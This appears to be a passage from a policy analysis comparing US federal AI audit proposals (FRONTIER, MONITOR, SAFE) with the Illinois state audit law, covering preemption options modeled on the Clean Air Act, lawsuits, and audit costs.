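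| FRONTIER, revised | IVOs | No binding safety standards | Presumably a new Commerce Department regulator | – | Leaves stronger laws in place | Trahan's bill, without Obernolte |
| MONITOR | IVOs | Government approval before release | Presumably a new Commerce Department regulator | – | Leaves stronger laws in place | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards set by the government | No private auditors to approve | Mostly after 18 months | Leaves stronger laws in place | House discussion draft |

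Under any of the December proposals, a developer could face both a state audit and a federal check. The Illinois Act lets developers follow equivalent federal rules, which might prevent duplication under FRONTIER or MONITOR. This option is less likely to help under SAFE, because a government evaluator might not count as an independent auditor.

SAFE would prevent developers from choosing lenient auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports this approach in principle, suggesting that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. It also warns that the effectiveness of a mandatory federal check before release is limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases.

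The cost of yearly audits looks manageable. If auditing ten developers took 27 full-time staff at $400,000 each, including overhead, the government would spend about $11 million a year, roughly a tenth of CAISI's proposed budget. Testing every model before its first internal use would cost much more, and the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire the evaluators.

Supporters of private auditors expect competition to improve methods faster than any agency could. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that supported the July bill, wanted "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes, according to Capitol Releases. Competition will improve methods only if auditors compete on accuracy, and auditors in Gujarat competed on price and leniency until someone began repeating their measurements.

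### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by September 17. Every bill still pending when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and some feared that Republicans would push a bill through before then. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) named the July FRONTIER Act as one candidate and a reported Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar as another, though the senators seemed a long way from a deal. Democratic control improves the chances of a bill that leaves state laws alone, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and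 the president can veto them.

The White House plan would displace state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All three December proposals would instead create a regulator and keep stronger state laws. A compromise would probably have to displace some state law in exchange for federal powers, as Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June. Trahan dropped that trade from her revised bill and has so far lost her Republican partner. SAFE has one Republican backer, Maloy.

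### Executive orders and lawsuits

Even if Congress does nothing, state laws face opposition from the administration. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

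An executive order can't cancel a state law. To displace one, the administration has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, or an agency has to issue an overriding rule under powers Congress gave it. The December accord doesn't displace the Illinois audit requirement either, since companies' voluntary promises have no effect on state law.

The early lawsuits challenged other kinds of AI law. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it exposed trade secrets and compelled the company to speak. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's case against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado has since replaced that law with a less demanding one.

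The Colorado argument has little bearing on catastrophic risk audits, but the California one is more relevant. A developer could object that Illinois forces it to publish an auditor's criticism, and perhaps details of its methods. Illinois could answer that the Act lets developers redact trade secrets. Those redactions make the audits less useful, but they would also make them easier to defend, as long as the state limited the redactions to the public copy.

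### Minimum, ceiling or shared job

Federal law can treat state rules in three main ways. It can set a minimum that states may exceed, set a ceiling that they may not, or set a standard and have states carry it out. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, does all three:

- **Minimum:** States may set stricter limits than the federal ones for factories and power plants, but not weaker ones.
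- **Ceiling:** States generally may not set their own emission limits for new cars.
- **Shared job:** The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides how much soot and ozone the air may contain, and each state writes a plan to meet those limits. If a state's plan fails, the EPA can impose its own.

The rule on cars has an unusual exception for California. Because the state regulated exhaust fumes before Congress took over in 1967, Congress let it keep setting its own limits if it obtained a waiver. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds one of a few specified faults, such as that California had no good basis for judging its rules at least as protective overall as the federal ones. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's limits if they copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. Carmakers therefore have to meet at most two sets of limits, however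 many states want stricter ones.

Congress also got the order right when it displaced state limits on car emissions in 1967, because federal officials had already written national limits for 1968 cars. The draft Great American AI Act would displace state audits before CAISI has written any audit rules.

The exception depends on federal permission, which a state can lose after an election. In 2025, Congress and President Trump canceled waivers that California needed to phase out new gasoline cars and tighten limits on trucks, and California sued.

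### Which form suits audits

A federal minimum suits a field whose practices are still developing, because states can add to it. If the first Illinois audits showed that auditors needed to keep copies of test results, Illinois could require this without waiting for Congress. The drawback is duplicated work, although shared audits would reduce it.

The case for a ceiling is strongest on technical matters, where differences between states add costs without adding much safety. States gain little from giving the same biologist different exams or setting different rules for storing pathogen data. MLex reports that Lehane, of OpenAI, prefers federal rules on auditors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Federal officials also have the classified intelligence that Thierer said states lack.

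But if federal law limits what states can require, any mistake in it applies nationwide. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. Bullock worries that the country could be left with 2026 rules for much more dangerous models, because Congress passes AI laws much less easily than states do. He would accept a trade in which federal audits replaced state audits but displaced little other state law.

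Having states carry out a federal standard makes less sense for audits than for air pollution. Air quality differs from state to state, but the same few AI developers serve every state, and fifty audit programs would compete for the same experts. States could usefully help with enforcement, as the Great American AI Act draft proposes, in case the Justice Department lost interest. However, the draft would pause a state's lawsuit whenever the Justice Department sued over the same violations, so a slow federal case could hold up a faster state one.

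The California car exception could be adapted for audits. Congress would write one federal audit, let Illinois keep its own if it was at least as demanding, and let other states copy the Illinois version exactly. If 80 percent of the work was common and states accepted each other's reports, a developer would pay for 1.2 audits, compared with 2.8 for ten different state versions:

0.8 + (2 × 0.2) = 1.2

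Congress would have to protect the exception better than it protected California's, perhaps by writing it into the statute instead of making it depend on an agency's waiver.

Whichever form Congress chose, it could close the gap by ending a state's audit duty for a developer only after a federally licensed auditor had delivered its first report on that developer. If CAISI took three years to license anyone, Illinois audits would continue, and developers that wanted a single national audit would have a reason to press for faster licensing.
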